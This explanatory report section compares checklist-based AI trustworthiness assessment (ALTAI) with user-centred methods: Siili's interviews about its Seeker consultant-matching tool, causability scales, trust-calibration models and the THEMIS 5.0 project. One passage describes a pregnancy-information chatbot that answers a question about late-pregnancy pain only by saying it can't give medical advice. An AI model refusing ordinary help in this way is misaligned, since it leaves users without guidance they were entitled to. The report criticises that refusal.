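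ALTAI's questions on emotional attachment and addiction help only if a team recognises that they apply. The engineers who assessed an emergency braking system rightly considered attachment irrelevant. A company that sells a homework assistant might conclude the same from its product's purpose, and be wrong about the students who talk to it late at night because they have nobody else.

Even a company that took the question seriously couldn't give one answer for all its users. Almost half of Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. Young people who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness, but the researchers Gault quotes warn that they can't tell why. Lonely people may turn to AI, AI companionship may affect users' social lives, or something else may explain both the loneliness and the AI use.

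Developers would need to know which explanation applies to a particular user before choosing a remedy. A daily time limit might help someone who has stopped seeing friends because of a chatbot, but it could take away a source of comfort from someone who was lonely before they used one. Digital Wellness Lab (2026) similarly concludes from a study of teenagers in Brazil, France and the United States that what they gain or risk from AI depends on where they live, how often they use it and who they are. The lab's researchers were also Gallup's partners in the November survey.

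Some requirements still apply to every use. People should know they are dealing with an AI system whether they are translating a recipe or discussing a quarrel, and a developer should protect their data in both cases. A developer could also study conversation records to find the most common uses, then assess each one separately.

However, reading people's conversations creates its own privacy problem, and even complete records would leave out much of their situation. For example, a student revising for a biology exam and someone with kidney disease who is considering taking ibuprofen might type the same question about whether it is safe to take every day. Unless they mention their circumstances, the developer can't tell them apart.

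## How does an assessment that starts from users work?

In *Improving Trustworthiness of AI Solutions*, Vianello, Laine and Tuomi (2022) present an assessment method that uses interviews to learn about users' situations. They ask people 26 questions about a real decision that involved an AI system, then use the answers to work out how to improve the system. All three worked at Siili Solutions, a Finnish digital consultancy, and they tried the method on Seeker, a tool that helps Siili choose consultants for customers' projects.

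Siili's *A bottom-up approach to designing trustworthy AI solutions* (2022), a blog post by two of them and a colleague, contrasts the method with predefined frameworks such as the European list. The writers accept that these frameworks ensure every known requirement gets attention, whoever does the assessment. But in their experience, the frameworks are laborious, especially for small and medium-sized companies, and can miss details of a user's situation. They wanted a way to discover new objectives for a system rather than check whether it meets existing ones.

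Vianello and colleagues think of trust in terms of contracts, which are the principles, requirements or functions that a system is supposed to fulfil. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can fulfil that contract. They also assume that a system becomes more trustworthy as it fulfils a wider variety of contracts, so adding a function can count as an improvement in trustworthiness. That assumption goes too far, because a calculator that only adds, and always adds correctly, is no less trustworthy than one that also multiplies. A missing function makes a system less trustworthy only if people could reasonably expect the system to have it.

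### Causability

An explanation can be accurate but useless to the person who receives it. *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2019) therefore distinguishes explainability from causability. Explainability is technical and means highlighting the parts of a model or its input that contributed to a result. Causability is how much causal understanding of the result an explanation gives a particular user in a particular context. An X-ray with the suspicious area highlighted might have high causability for a radiologist and almost none for the patient.

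To measure causability, Holzinger and colleagues wrote the System Causability Scale, modelled on a popular usability questionnaire from 1986. Users rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One is "I could change the level of detail on demand", and another is about whether the user found inconsistencies between explanations. The score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50.

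In one example, a doctor from the Ottawa Hospital rated a tool that estimates a patient's risk of coronary artery disease over ten years. The ratings came to 43 points, a score of 0.86. The doctor gave only 3 points to the statement that the data included all relevant causal factors. The rating doesn't show which factor was missing, so a developer who wanted to fix the problem would have to ask the doctor.

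*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) had the same difficulty when it used the scale with experts and lay people. Participants who intervened in the model's work rated several statements lower, including the one about understanding the explanations. The researchers suspect a mismatch between how people and the model make decisions, but ratings alone can't show where it is.

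Comparing scores is also risky. Holzinger and colleagues warn that adding up the ratings can mislead, because the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" may not be the same size as the other steps. The wording of the items matters too. Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025) translated the items into Italian and back, and interviewed end-users about them, to produce the Italian version in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*.

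### The 26 questions

Vianello and colleagues turned the ten statements into open questions and added an eleventh. For example, the statement about needing more references became a question about whether the person needed outside information to understand the consultants' skills and availability.

Vianello and colleagues also wanted to know what people consider besides the explanation, so they wrote three more sets of questions based on ethical theories. Utilitarianism judges an action by its consequences. Deontology holds that people have duties and rights that good consequences can't override. Virtue ethics focuses on good character, and the researchers take it to mean following higher principles, such as honesty or generosity, even when no rule requires it. They borrowed ideas for all three sets from existing questionnaires on trust in automated systems.

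| Set | Questions | Source, besides their own framework | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causability | 11 | System Causability Scale | "What did you do after reading the matching consultants info?" |
| Utility | 7 | Items on predictability, reliability, safety and efficiency | "What are the benefits of the recommendations you got from Seeker?" |
| Deontology | 4 | Items on faith and confidence in a system | "Do you believe the people you mentioned follow the rules and policies?" |
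| Virtue ethics | 4 | Items on personal attachment to a system | "Does the Siili allocation management process in general respect Siili values?" |

The assessment uses three theories because users can judge the same system on different grounds. One loan officer might accept a credit score because the bank has had fewer defaults since it introduced scoring. Another might want to know whether the score is legal, and a third might find it dishonest to give customers a reason she doesn't understand. An interviewer who asked only about results would hear the first view and miss the other two.

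The questions fit the theories only loosely. "Do you trust the recommendations you got from Seeker?" is in the deontology set, although it has little to do with duties or rights. Someone who calls a recommendation unethical could be thinking of its consequences, a broken rule or a company value. The loose fit does little harm if the aim is to get people talking, and the same need often came up under two or three sets at Siili. But counting the problems under each heading would not show whether a system is weak on, say, virtue.

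People could answer many of the questions with yes or no, although Vianello and colleagues call them open-ended. The results therefore depend heavily on the interviewer, who can add follow-up questions when something interesting comes up. If a nurse says they trust the sepsis alerts "mostly", the interviewer should ask about the last alert they didn't trust.

### From an interview to a change

The method works only with a real decision, so a general conversation about whether nurses like AI would not be enough. It requires a workplace or other social setting, a person with a real need, and an AI system, which may be a prototype. The system must produce a recommendation, decision or explanation that leads to an action. The night nurse's sepsis alert meets these conditions because the nurse has to call the doctor or wait.

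After the interviews, the method has four steps:

1. The team looks through the answers for problems.
2. It turns the problems into improvements that are specific enough for the developers' backlog, their list of work to be done.
3. It connects each improvement to ethical considerations and to the organisation's values and business.
4. It generalises the improvements into design principles for other AI systems.

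The third step is partly persuasion. Developers usually have more requests than time, and Siili's blog post suggests that an improvement is more likely to get done if there are several reasons for it. That is probably true, but relying on this favours improvements that also benefit the company. Suppose the night nurse wants fewer alerts and the hospital would have to pay for a second doctor to make that safe. The improvement could stay on the backlog for years because the business argument for it would be weak, even though the ethical argument would be strong.

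### The Seeker case

Siili had more than 750 employees when Vianello and colleagues did their study. When a customer needs help with a project, a sales manager or a consultant's supervisor can paste the request into Seeker. The tool extracts the skills it mentions, compares them with the profiles that consultants have filled in, and ranks the consultants, giving each a score and a list of matching keywords. People still discuss the candidates and decide whom to assign. Their choices affect the customer's project, the company's income and the consultants' careers.

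The ten interviewees were three sales managers, five supervisors and two consultants. Three took part in a pilot that covered only causability. The other seven were due to answer the full set of questions in two sessions. However, the consultants skipped the causability questions because they have no access to Seeker, and one supervisor missed that session.

| Role | Interviewed | Answered causability questions | Answered the three ethics sets |
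|---|---|---|---|
| Sales managers | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Supervisors | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Consultants | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 7 |

So only four people answered all 26 questions. Before the interviews, the managers and supervisors used Seeker to find someone for a recent request, so they could talk about results they had just seen. They shared their screens during the interviews. The interviewers asked the consultants about their experience of being allocated to projects and whether they knew about Seeker.

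#### Unclear rankings

Users could see which keywords had matched, but they couldn't tell where the keywords came from. A consultant might match "SQL Server", a database program, because they had worked with it for ten years, had managed a project that used it, or wanted to learn it. One supervisor always checked consultants' profiles for this reason. A sales manager and another supervisor wanted to know how many years and projects of experience a consultant had with each skill.

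Vianello and colleagues propose that Seeker should show the source of each keyword, the consultant's years of experience and interest in the skill, and related keywords it didn't count. A user could then notice a good candidate whose profile mentions only other Microsoft database tools. The general principle is that an AI system should explain the reasons for a result, similar reasons it left out, and the context of both.

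#### Changing projects

Seeker recommends only available consultants. Some interviewees pointed out that it never suggests moving someone from their current project to one that would suit them better. One consultant said that colleagues had left the company because they disliked their projects.

Vianello and colleagues propose improving Seeker by having it suggest a change of project when there is good reason to expect a better fit. They acknowledge that every change causes disruption and costs, which the benefits would have to outweigh. They generalise the proposal into a principle that AI systems should consider a wider range of options and score them from the perspectives of different stakeholders.

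#### Possible discrimination

A supervisor and a consultant thought bias could affect allocations, for example bias about someone's age, but they didn't show that it had. Siili couldn't easily check because Seeker provided no statistics on how projects and periods without work were distributed across groups.

Under the proposed improvement, Seeker would check these distributions and alert managers to unusual patterns. Vianello and colleagues don't treat equal distribution of projects as a goal in itself, because customers need particular skills. They also want organisations to check what happens before and after a recommendation. For instance, Seeker might rank older and younger consultants fairly on their skills while supervisors offer more training to the younger ones.

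The proposal could create a privacy problem. Besides age, the sensitive categories it mentions include well-being and relationships. Many employees would prefer their employer to have no data on these, yet none of the 26 questions is about privacy.

#### Consultants' wishes

Siili already asks consultants to rate their interest in each skill from 0 ("I don't want to touch this") to 5. It also lets them refuse to work for certain companies and industries, for example on ethical grounds. But Seeker didn't use either kind of information when it ranked consultants. One consultant wanted to mark companies and fields that interested them. A sales manager thought that seeing consultants' wishes would save time, because managers currently learn about those wishes only in later conversations.

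Seeker should therefore give more weight to skills that consultants want to use, and leave consultants out of results for industries they have refused. The corresponding design principle is that AI systems that rank people should treat those people's wishes as weights or complete bans.

This principle shows how hard it is to generalise from one tool. The principle makes sense for consultants, who can resign if they get projects they hate, but not for credit scoring, where nearly every applicant wants the loan. Vianello and colleagues partly recognise this and consider the principle most important where the people being ranked have, or should have, significant power over the decision.

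### Would ALTAI have led to the same improvements?

Vianello and colleagues believe their method can reveal improvements that other toolkits would miss. They didn't test this by assessing Seeker with a predefined list, but readers can check whether ALTAI has questions that would lead to each of the five improvements.

| Improvement to Seeker | Closest subjects in ALTAI's questions | Match |
|---|---|---|
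| Show where matching keywords come from | Explaining decisions to users; tracing the data behind a recommendation | Close |
| Show related keywords that weren't counted | Informing users about the criteria and limitations of decisions | Partial |
| Check how results are distributed across groups | Testing and monitoring for bias; groups that outcomes might affect disproportionately | Close |
| Suggest a change of project | Effects on work and work arrangements; whether the system meets its intended goals | General |
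| Take account of consultants' wishes | "The variety of preferences and abilities in society" | General |

ALTAI plainly covers explanation and discrimination. A team that asked Seeker's users whether they understood its recommendations would have heard complaints about the keywords, and a team that answered the questions on bias would have noticed that there were no statistics. It is less clear that ALTAI covers the keywords Seeker didn't count. Its questions cover the limitations of a system's decisions, but a team could answer with an error rate and never think of showing users what the system had missed.

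The match is much weaker for changing projects. A team could truthfully answer that Seeker affects work arrangements, inform the staff and do nothing more. It might also conclude that Seeker meets its intended goal of finding available consultants. Only someone who thinks that goal is too narrow would see the problem.

The question about preferences could cover the consultants' wishes, but the High-Level Expert Group on AI put it in the subsection on accessibility, just before questions about disabilities and screen readers. A team answering it would probably think about whether everyone can use the interface and overlook a consultant who refuses to work for a gambling company. In the introduction to the section on work, the experts write that AI systems should "aim for the creation of meaningful work", which is very close to what the consultants wanted, but none of the questions that follow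 are about this aim.

So ALTAI contains no question that leads directly to two of the five improvements. This fits the argument that a fixed list can miss what matters in a particular situation, but it doesn't prove that an ALTAI team at Siili would have missed those two improvements. The team could have included a consultant, who might have raised both problems under one of the general questions. It is also easier to judge which questions lead to an improvement once someone has suggested it.

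The choice of interviewees may have mattered more than the choice of questions. Both consultants are people affected by Seeker, not its end-users, and Vianello and colleagues cite them for both improvements that ALTAI barely covers. ALTAI includes a question about whether a system's developers engaged with its possible end-users or "subjects", its term for those affected. A company that took this question seriously might have had the same conversations.

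Someone might also object that these two improvements are useful features but have little to do with trustworthiness. The objection is stronger for changing projects, because Siili never led anyone to expect that Seeker would suggest it. It is weaker for consultants' wishes, because Siili says that its employees' passion should guide its choice of work, along with competence and customer demand. Siili also asks consultants to record their interests, so they could reasonably expect the company's own tool to use the answers. In a company without that policy, the same request might be an ordinary feature suggestion.

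A fair test would need two teams of similar size and experience to assess the same system, one with ALTAI and the other with the interviews. Independent judges could then rate the problems each team found without knowing which method that team had used. In the 2022 blog post, Siili offered to compare its results with clients' earlier top-down assessments, but no such comparison seems to have been published.

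### How strong is the evidence?

The Seeker study shows that ten people's answers can produce specific suggestions for a system. It provides much less evidence that the suggestions were right or that they would make the system more trustworthy.

Siili's employees studied Siili's own tool by interviewing their colleagues. They understood how the company allocates consultants and what its values were supposed to mean, which helped. But a consultant may hesitate to tell a colleague that the company's processes are unethical. Siili also offers the method to clients, so it had a commercial interest in a good result.

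Vianello and colleagues looked through the interview answers as a whole, tagged the problems and thought of improvements in brainstorming workshops. They deliberately didn't analyse the interviews systematically. In a more formal study, two or more researchers would independently label each statement and compare their labels. The team's approach is normal in software design, but outsiders can't tell why it chose these five improvements, or whether another team would have chosen different ones.

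They also didn't measure the effect of the improvements. They don't report that Siili made any of the changes, and they acknowledge that the benefits would depend on later design decisions. If Siili had changed Seeker, it could have tested whether users picked fewer unsuitable candidates and whether consultants were happier with their projects a year later. The published ALTAI studies have the same weakness.

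The interviews also had practical problems. They were in English, which wasn't the native language of many participants, and a few people asked what certain questions meant. Others found that questions overlapped. Vianello and colleagues consider the overlap useful because it made people think about the process from several angles. Some participants said they had never considered which laws applied to the process.

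The claim that the method leads to more concrete advice is only partly convincing. Vianello and colleagues consider their proposed improvements closer to items on a developer's backlog than the recommendations from an early Z-Inspection case were. That may be true of the case they cite, but the Copenhagen team's advice to show dispatchers which words contributed most to an alert is as concrete as the proposal to show where Seeker's keywords come from.

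More than four years after publication, there is no well-known study of the method by people outside Siili, or of its use on another system. Vianello and colleagues called their study a first step and planned to try the method in other settings, including with customers. A hospital or bank that wanted to use it would have to rewrite many of the questions, because they refer to Seeker, consultants or Siili.

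### Other methods that start from users

Several other research teams have tried to find out what users need from AI systems. Their work helps in judging the interviews at Siili because it involved different people and different kinds of software.

#### The XAI Question Bank

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) collected questions that users might ask to understand an AI system. They called the collection the XAI (explainable AI) Question Bank. They began with nine categories based on what existing techniques could explain, such as why the system made a prediction, what data it learned from, and what would have to change for it to make a different prediction.

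They then interviewed 20 designers and other specialists in user experience at IBM. The interviews contained 170 questions from users, of which 124 fitted the nine categories. Of the other 46, the researchers excluded 22 that didn't apply to AI products in general and used the remaining 24 to extend the bank. Leaving those 22 out is reasonable for a general tool, but they may have been important to the people who asked them.

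Interviews with designers show why a user's situation matters. A designer of a supply-chain tool explained that users wanted to know why a delivery would be late, because the reason determined what they did next. They could do nothing about the weather, but a quick phone call might solve a smaller problem. A designer of software for doctors thought that recommending treatments was the wrong place to start, because doctors already knew how to choose a treatment and needed help with everything around that decision.

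Liao and colleagues spoke to designers, not users. Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, therefore tested the bank with 12 art historians. Each used an image search tool on museum collections for about 25 minutes, working on a task from their own research and saying aloud what they were thinking. Three researchers separately matched these comments to the bank's 49 questions, then discussed their differences until they agreed.

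Sipos and colleagues found 11 questions missing from the bank. The art historians wanted to know what a button did, which museum a picture came from, whether the tool learned from their use of it, and who was responsible for it. The researchers also had trouble telling some of the existing questions apart. They still consider the bank a useful starting point, but recommend that teams adapt it to each use.

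The question bank therefore has the same weakness as ALTAI, even though it is meant to represent users. Its questions were written before anyone had watched these art historians at work. The new questions will help the next team, but they come from one profession using one tool, and Sipos and colleagues expect studies of other users to produce more questions.

Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, turned the idea into a procedure in which designers and engineers collect users' questions about a system, then use them to choose explanation techniques, design the interface and evaluate the result. The paper demonstrates it on software that predicts adverse events in healthcare. The procedure gives engineers more guidance than the interviews at Siili because it matches common questions to techniques for answering them. But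 it covers only explanations, so while it could have helped Siili fix the unclear keywords, it would probably not have led anyone to ask consultants which industries they wanted to avoid.

#### Recording what users care about

McAleer and Borotis describe the EU-funded THEMIS 5.0 project's Persona Analyser, which identifies the qualities users consider most important in an AI system and summarises them in plain language. A summary might show that someone puts fairness before robustness. People who work in healthcare, ports and journalism helped develop the project's tools, and they wanted short summaries, with details only on request.

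This is quicker than an interview, but people's concerns were more specific than such a summary. Journalists said that accuracy varied between languages, which could distort research on misinformation. Port operators worried that a system might favour certain ships or companies. A profile might record only that the journalists care about accuracy and the port operators about fairness, and a developer would still have to ask what they meant. A profile could also be out of date within hours if priorities change with the situation, as they do for the night nurse when the only doctor becomes busy.

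#### Information about pregnancy and birth

*Where is this coming from?* (2026) concerns people looking for information about pregnancy, birth and the period afterwards. The researchers showed participants an AI design probe, a prototype meant to start a discussion, and identified four things that current evaluations pay too little attention to:

- whether the system offers a constructive alternative when it refuses to answer
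- whether users understand its limits and uncertainty without relying on it too much
- whether it helps them ask clearer questions and speak up for themselves in their care
- whether it reassures them without persuading them unduly

ALTAI has questions about over-reliance and manipulation, and one about what happens when a system has low confidence in a result, but none about helping users speak up for themselves. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a pain in late pregnancy is normal, and it replies only that it can't give medical advice. An assessor might count this as safe because it avoids a wrong answer. A better reply would also tell the person to call their midwife now and say when the pain started and how often it comes back.

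## Can users' judgements replace fixed requirements, or only add to them?

Users' judgements can add to fixed requirements, but they can't replace them. People often misjudge AI systems, and a system can harm people who never use it. Some requirements also protect rights that nobody should lose just because users want a quicker or cheaper system. But users know things about their own work that no expert list contains, so several research teams have tried to combine users' judgements with fixed requirements.

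### How people judge a system

Nobody can observe a system's trustworthiness directly. A pharmacist whose software marks prescriptions "clear" or "check" sees the labels, hears what colleagues think of them and perhaps reads an accuracy figure in the manual. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, call such evidence "cues" and model how people use them to judge a system. They adapted the model from research on how people judge one another. For example, if a new colleague wears bright colours and talks a lot, we may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that they are an extravert.

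The judgement a person reaches is the system's perceived trustworthiness. In the model, its accuracy depends on four conditions.

| Condition | Meaning | How it could fail in the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The cue is a good guide to the system's qualities | Pharmacists judge the software by its maker's famous brand |
| Availability | People have access to the cue | The supplier doesn't publish its test results for kidney patients |
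| Detection | People notice the cue | The supplier publishes the results behind a link that nobody opens |
| Utilisation | People interpret the cue correctly and give it the right weight | Pharmacists read "98% accurate" and assume that the software catches nearly all dangerous combinations |

Accuracy figures are easy to misread. If 2 prescriptions in 100 contain a dangerous combination, software that marked every prescription "clear" would be 98% accurate and catch none of the dangerous ones.

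In this model, a system's actual trustworthiness also depends partly on the person using it, because people have different standards. Schlicker and colleagues compare these standards to a personal list of requirements. A diagnostic tool that is right 85% of the time might serve a beginner well, while an expert who is more accurate than that without it might reasonably demand 95%. When people judge a system, they tick the requirements they think it meets, cross out those they think it doesn't, and leave blank any they are unsure about. Users can therefore be the best authority on what belongs on their list and still misjudge whether a system meets those requirements.

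### Over-trust and under-trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy a system is, but people can trust a system too much or too little. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) defines overtrust as relying on a system when that is a mistake, and disuse as not relying on it when that would be correct.

Making people more cautious in general means they follow fewer of a system's wrong outputs but ignore more of its correct ones. Suppose the pharmacist sees 100 of the software's labels, of which 90 are right. If they follow every label, they follow ten wrong ones. If they lose confidence and follow a random half, they follow only about five wrong labels, but they also ignore about 45 correct ones. To do better, they need some way to recognise which labels are wrong. Visser and colleagues mention methods that might help, such as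 showing people a system's past performance, its limitations or examples of its failures.

Personal experience is a poor substitute for such information. Schlicker and colleagues cite experiments in which a few personal experiences influenced lay people's opinions of a system more than the results of large-scale tests did. Early errors also seem to affect their opinions more than later ones.

A few uses can give people a misleading impression of how accurate a tool is. If errors occur at random, about 33% of people who try a tool that is right 80% of the time will see no mistakes in their first five uses, while about 23% of people who try one that is right 95% of the time will see at least one. If everyone judged by those five uses, many people would rate the worse tool above the better one.

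Research has found that people often overestimate automated systems at first (automation bias) and often underestimate them after seeing them fail (algorithm aversion). Insufficient trust may also be why the alerts in Copenhagen helped dispatchers so little.

Most of the experiments that Schlicker and colleagues cite on these points date from before chatbots were widely used, and their own paper is conceptual and doesn't test the model. But there is little reason to think that chatbots are easier to judge. Mehrotra and colleagues cite a 2023 study of ChatGPT's answers in simulated legal cases, which found that lay people often trusted it too much. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) compares how students and employees see their university's own chatbot and ChatGPT. It extends the cue model to perceived privacy and perceived hallucinations (false statements that a chatbot presents as fact).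 Privacy is especially hard to judge from cues, because a student can't see on the screen who will read a conversation later.

### Judgements that spread

People also judge a system by what others think of it. In the cue model, everyone who judges a system can produce new cues for the next person. For example, a developer publishes accuracy figures, a certification body awards a label, a manager praises the product, or a colleague seems happy with it. Relying on these cues saves time, since few users could test a system themselves, but it also spreads errors. Schlicker and colleagues mention the fraudulent data in the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example of deliberately deceptive cues.

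An honest recommendation can also mislead someone whose standards differ from the recommender's. Suppose a senior nurse praises a sepsis alert system because it rarely misses a case, and a night nurse relies on that praise. The night nurse may care more about false alarms, which the senior nurse never considered. If the hospital then surveys 50 nurses and 45 say they trust the system, the result may reflect the influence of one respected colleague.

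Companies would also have a reason to exploit users' judgements if those judgements replaced testing. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) warns that people can manipulate cues to create unwarranted trust in a system. A friendlier voice is cheaper to build than a more accurate model, and it would raise a system's ratings whether the system was good or bad.

The best defence of users' judgements is that experts rely on cues too. An assessor who reads a supplier's test report relies on a cue the supplier produced. The four ALTAI assessments of the Norwegian product recommender also differed widely on its transparency, so expertise alone doesn't make a judgement accurate. The advantage of a fixed requirement is that it can oblige someone to produce a relevant cue that neither the expert nor the pharmacist would otherwise have, such as a test of the software on kidney patients.

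### People who never use the system

Even users who judged a system perfectly would judge it by their own standards. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of software that classifies melanoma with 95% accuracy on light skin and 80% on dark skin. A user who requires 90% accuracy should trust it if they have light skin but not if they have dark skin.

Now suppose dermatologists are the users, and nine in ten of their patients have light skin. The software will be right 93.5% of the time for them, so they could honestly report that it meets the 90% standard. Interviewing more dermatologists wouldn't help, because they would all have similar experiences. A requirement to compare accuracy between groups would reveal the problem even if no user had noticed it.

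In other cases users know about a conflict and benefit from it. Staff in a benefits office might like software that automatically rejects incomplete applications because it shortens their queue, but an applicant who can't get a document from a former employer would object to it. Managers have a third set of interests. Schlicker and colleagues expect organisations that deploy AI to consider a system trustworthy if it promises higher profits, lower costs or more satisfied employees.

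An obvious remedy is to interview affected people as well as users. The Seeker interviews show the value of this, since the consultants raised problems that ALTAI barely covers. But interviews don't settle whose view should prevail. If the benefits office decided by majority, the many applicants with ordinary problems would outvote the few with unusual ones. The office also can't interview everyone affected, because nobody knows yet who will apply for benefits next year. TRUST-AI, a European workshop in August 2026, invited papers on how to manage conflicting priorities between stakeholders, so researchers evidently don't regard the problem as solved.

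### Rights that users can't give up

Suppose a call centre introduces software that recognises emotions in its employees' voices, and pays a bonus to those who sound cheerful. Most employees might welcome the software because of the bonus, but the AI Act bans this use even if they do. There are good reasons not to let a staff survey decide. Employees can't easily refuse what their employer wants, so their approval is weak evidence that they agree. And an employee with depression would lose income under a system that most colleagues had approved.

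Users may also accept too little. In the cue model, a system becomes more trustworthy relative to a person's standards when that person lowers them. Schlicker and colleagues think lowering standards can be useful when someone expects near perfection from a machine. But people also lower their standards because they have given up, like the private banker in the study by Benk and colleagues. If assessors relied only on users' standards, a company could improve its results by teaching its customers to expect less.

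For some protections, it is right to object that fixed requirements are paternalistic and that adults should be free to trade their privacy for convenience. A rule that stopped patients from agreeing to share their medical records with researchers, for example, would show little respect for their autonomy. But a requirement for clear information and an easy way to refuse can protect the choice without dictating the result. The objection is much weaker when the choice harms other people, or when someone could lose their job by refusing.

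### Trust as a contract

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) offer a way to divide the work between users and tests. Like Vianello and colleagues, they use "contract" to mean a specific thing a system is supposed to do. A person trusts an AI model to fulfil a contract if they believe it can do so and accept being vulnerable to what it does.

Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. One test is whether the person's trust would change if the model's ability to keep the contract changed. Suppose the contract is that the pharmacy software catches at least 95% of dangerous drug combinations, and someone secretly alters it to catch only 60%. If the pharmacists would then trust it less, for instance because they regularly see test results, their trust is warranted. If they would trust it just as much because they like the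 brand, their trust is unwarranted. This holds even if the software was excellent before the change, because they were right to rely on it only by luck.

The definition requires only that such a change is possible in theory, but researchers can also make the change in practice. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* describes an analysis in which researchers vary the quality of a model and measure how people's trust changes. A hospital could give one group of pharmacists the good version and another group the bad one, using fictitious prescriptions so that no patient is at risk. If both groups reported the same trust after a week, the hospital would know that its pharmacists couldn't tell the difference.

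Jacovi and colleagues also define warranted distrust, in which a person distrusts a model because it really can't keep the contract. An assessment should therefore aim for trust that rises and falls with the system's quality, rather than simply for higher trust.

On this account, users can help decide what a system should commit to, but someone still has to test whether it keeps the commitment. For example, a night nurse is well placed to propose that nurses should be able to postpone a sepsis alert without the hospital counting it as ignored. Once the hospital has agreed, anyone can test this by postponing 20 alerts in a training version of the software and looking at the report. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that users' ability to evaluate a system doesn't make the system itself more accurate or reliable.

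A contract can also be a bad one. A companion chatbot that could keep lonely people talking for four hours a day would be trustworthy to a contract that required it to. Jacovi and colleagues' definition of trustworthiness doesn't rule this out, so someone still has to decide which contracts are acceptable. Fixed requirements can do that, and can also supply contracts users wouldn't think of. The people Benk and colleagues interviewed were unsure what auditability meant, so they would have been unlikely to ask for it.

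Some commitments are hard to test, whichever account is right. A hospital can check how its software counts postponed alerts, but it has no comparable check for whether a system treats dying patients with dignity. Assessors have to use judgement for such commitments, and the views of patients and nurses may be the best evidence they have.

### Starting with users and continuing with a list

The simplest combination is to study the users' situation first and then work through a checklist. If an interviewer starts with the checklist, users may repeat what is on it. The teacher in the study by Benk and colleagues changed their mind about which standards mattered most during a single interview about them, which suggests that discussing a list can influence what people say.

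Tokas and colleagues used a modest version of this approach in Norway. They consider ALTAI's limited awareness of context a major weakness, along with its lack of help with trade-offs. They therefore mapped a buyer's journey through the website before filling in ALTAI, from searching for a used product to paying for it and receiving it. The map showed where buyers encountered AI, and the researchers chose to assess one of these systems, the product recommender.

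The buyer's journey determined only what the researchers and the company's staff assessed. They then answered the questions themselves, so if buyers had disagreed with the list, the assessors would have decided. The study had no comparison group that skipped the mapping, so it can't show whether the mapping helped.

A hospital could also interview nurses and patients, add their concerns to ALTAI's questions, and then answer the whole list. This would cover questions that ALTAI leaves out, but managers would still decide what to do when nurses' judgements conflict with the list, because ALTAI has no rule for such cases.

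### THEMIS 5.0

The EU-funded project THEMIS 5.0 is a more ambitious attempt to combine users' priorities with fixed requirements. It ran from October 2023 to September 2026 (EPTA, *Human-centered Trustworthiness Optimisation in Hybrid Decision Support*) and had 16 partners in eight countries (Fundación Valenciaport, *THEMIS 5.0*). It planned pilots with AI systems that support diagnosis in healthcare, detect disinformation in the media and predict when ships will arrive at ports, including one in Valencia.

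#### The method

Fikardos, Lepenioti and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness Optimisation Process*, describe how the project assesses and improves a system in four stages:

1. **Identify:** the people involved record the system's purpose, data, models and risks on standard forms, and state their preferences.
2. **Assess:** they measure the system's qualities and estimate its risks.
3. **Explore:** they try out technical remedies, such as giving some of the training data more weight, and rank the results.
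4. **Enhance:** human supervisors choose a remedy, and the team applies it and monitors the system.

The third stage uses both fixed requirements and users' preferences. The team first excludes any remedy that breaks a requirement, then ranks the others using weights that represent people's priorities.

As a simplified example, suppose a bank has three versions of a model, each scored out of 100 for fairness and for accuracy, and requires an accuracy of at least 65. The last three columns show each version's weighted average for people who give fairness 30%, 50% or 80% of the weight and accuracy the rest.

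| Version | Fairness | Accuracy | Fairness 30% | Fairness 50% | Fairness 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 76 | 80 | 86 |
| B | 70 | 85 | 80.5 | 77.5 | 73 |
| C | 95 | 55 | 67 | 75 | 87 |

Someone who gives fairness 80% of the weight would prefer version C, but the bank has already excluded it for being too inaccurate. Of the other two, B ranks higher if fairness gets 30% of the weight, and A ranks higher if fairness gets 50% or 80%.

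Fikardos and colleagues demonstrated the method with a more complex ranking formula and US census data from 1994. In their hypothetical scenarios, a bank wants to predict which clients earn more than $50,000 a year, without bias between men and women. They excluded four remedies for bias because they made the model too inaccurate. Some of the four also made it less fair on certain measures. Which of the remaining remedies ranked best depended on the weights.

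#### Who decides?

When users' judgements conflict with a fixed requirement, the requirement takes precedence. This is right for legal duties and fundamental rights, but the method doesn't guarantee that the fixed requirements are the ones that protect people. In the demonstration, a minimum level of accuracy eliminated remedies for bias. A bank could set a strict minimum for accuracy and a lenient one for fairness, and the procedure would run the same way.

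Users may also have little influence on the weights. In the formal description, the weights stand for "organisational or supervisor preferences", although the demonstration refers to the preferences of stakeholders in general. Human supervisors then make the final choice. If loan officers and managers want different weights, the outcome depends on whose weights the bank enters.

The Persona Analyser, a tool for identifying what users consider important, asks them to prioritise fairness, accuracy and robustness. The night nurse's request for a way to postpone alerts doesn't fit any of these categories. ATC, the company that developed the tool, reports in *Towards a human-centric AI Trustworthiness Assessment Framework* that people without technical training often struggle to understand the trade-offs and so can't set priorities with confidence. The tool tries to help by translating technical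 concepts into everyday examples. ATC also warns that users' input can introduce bias.

Another part of the project could help users judge a system. McAleer and Borotis report that the project's tools assess a model's accuracy for individual cases, as well as overall and for particular groups. If this works, a doctor could learn that a generally reliable model is probably wrong about a particular patient. People need this kind of information to avoid trusting a system too much or too little.

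#### Evidence and recommendations

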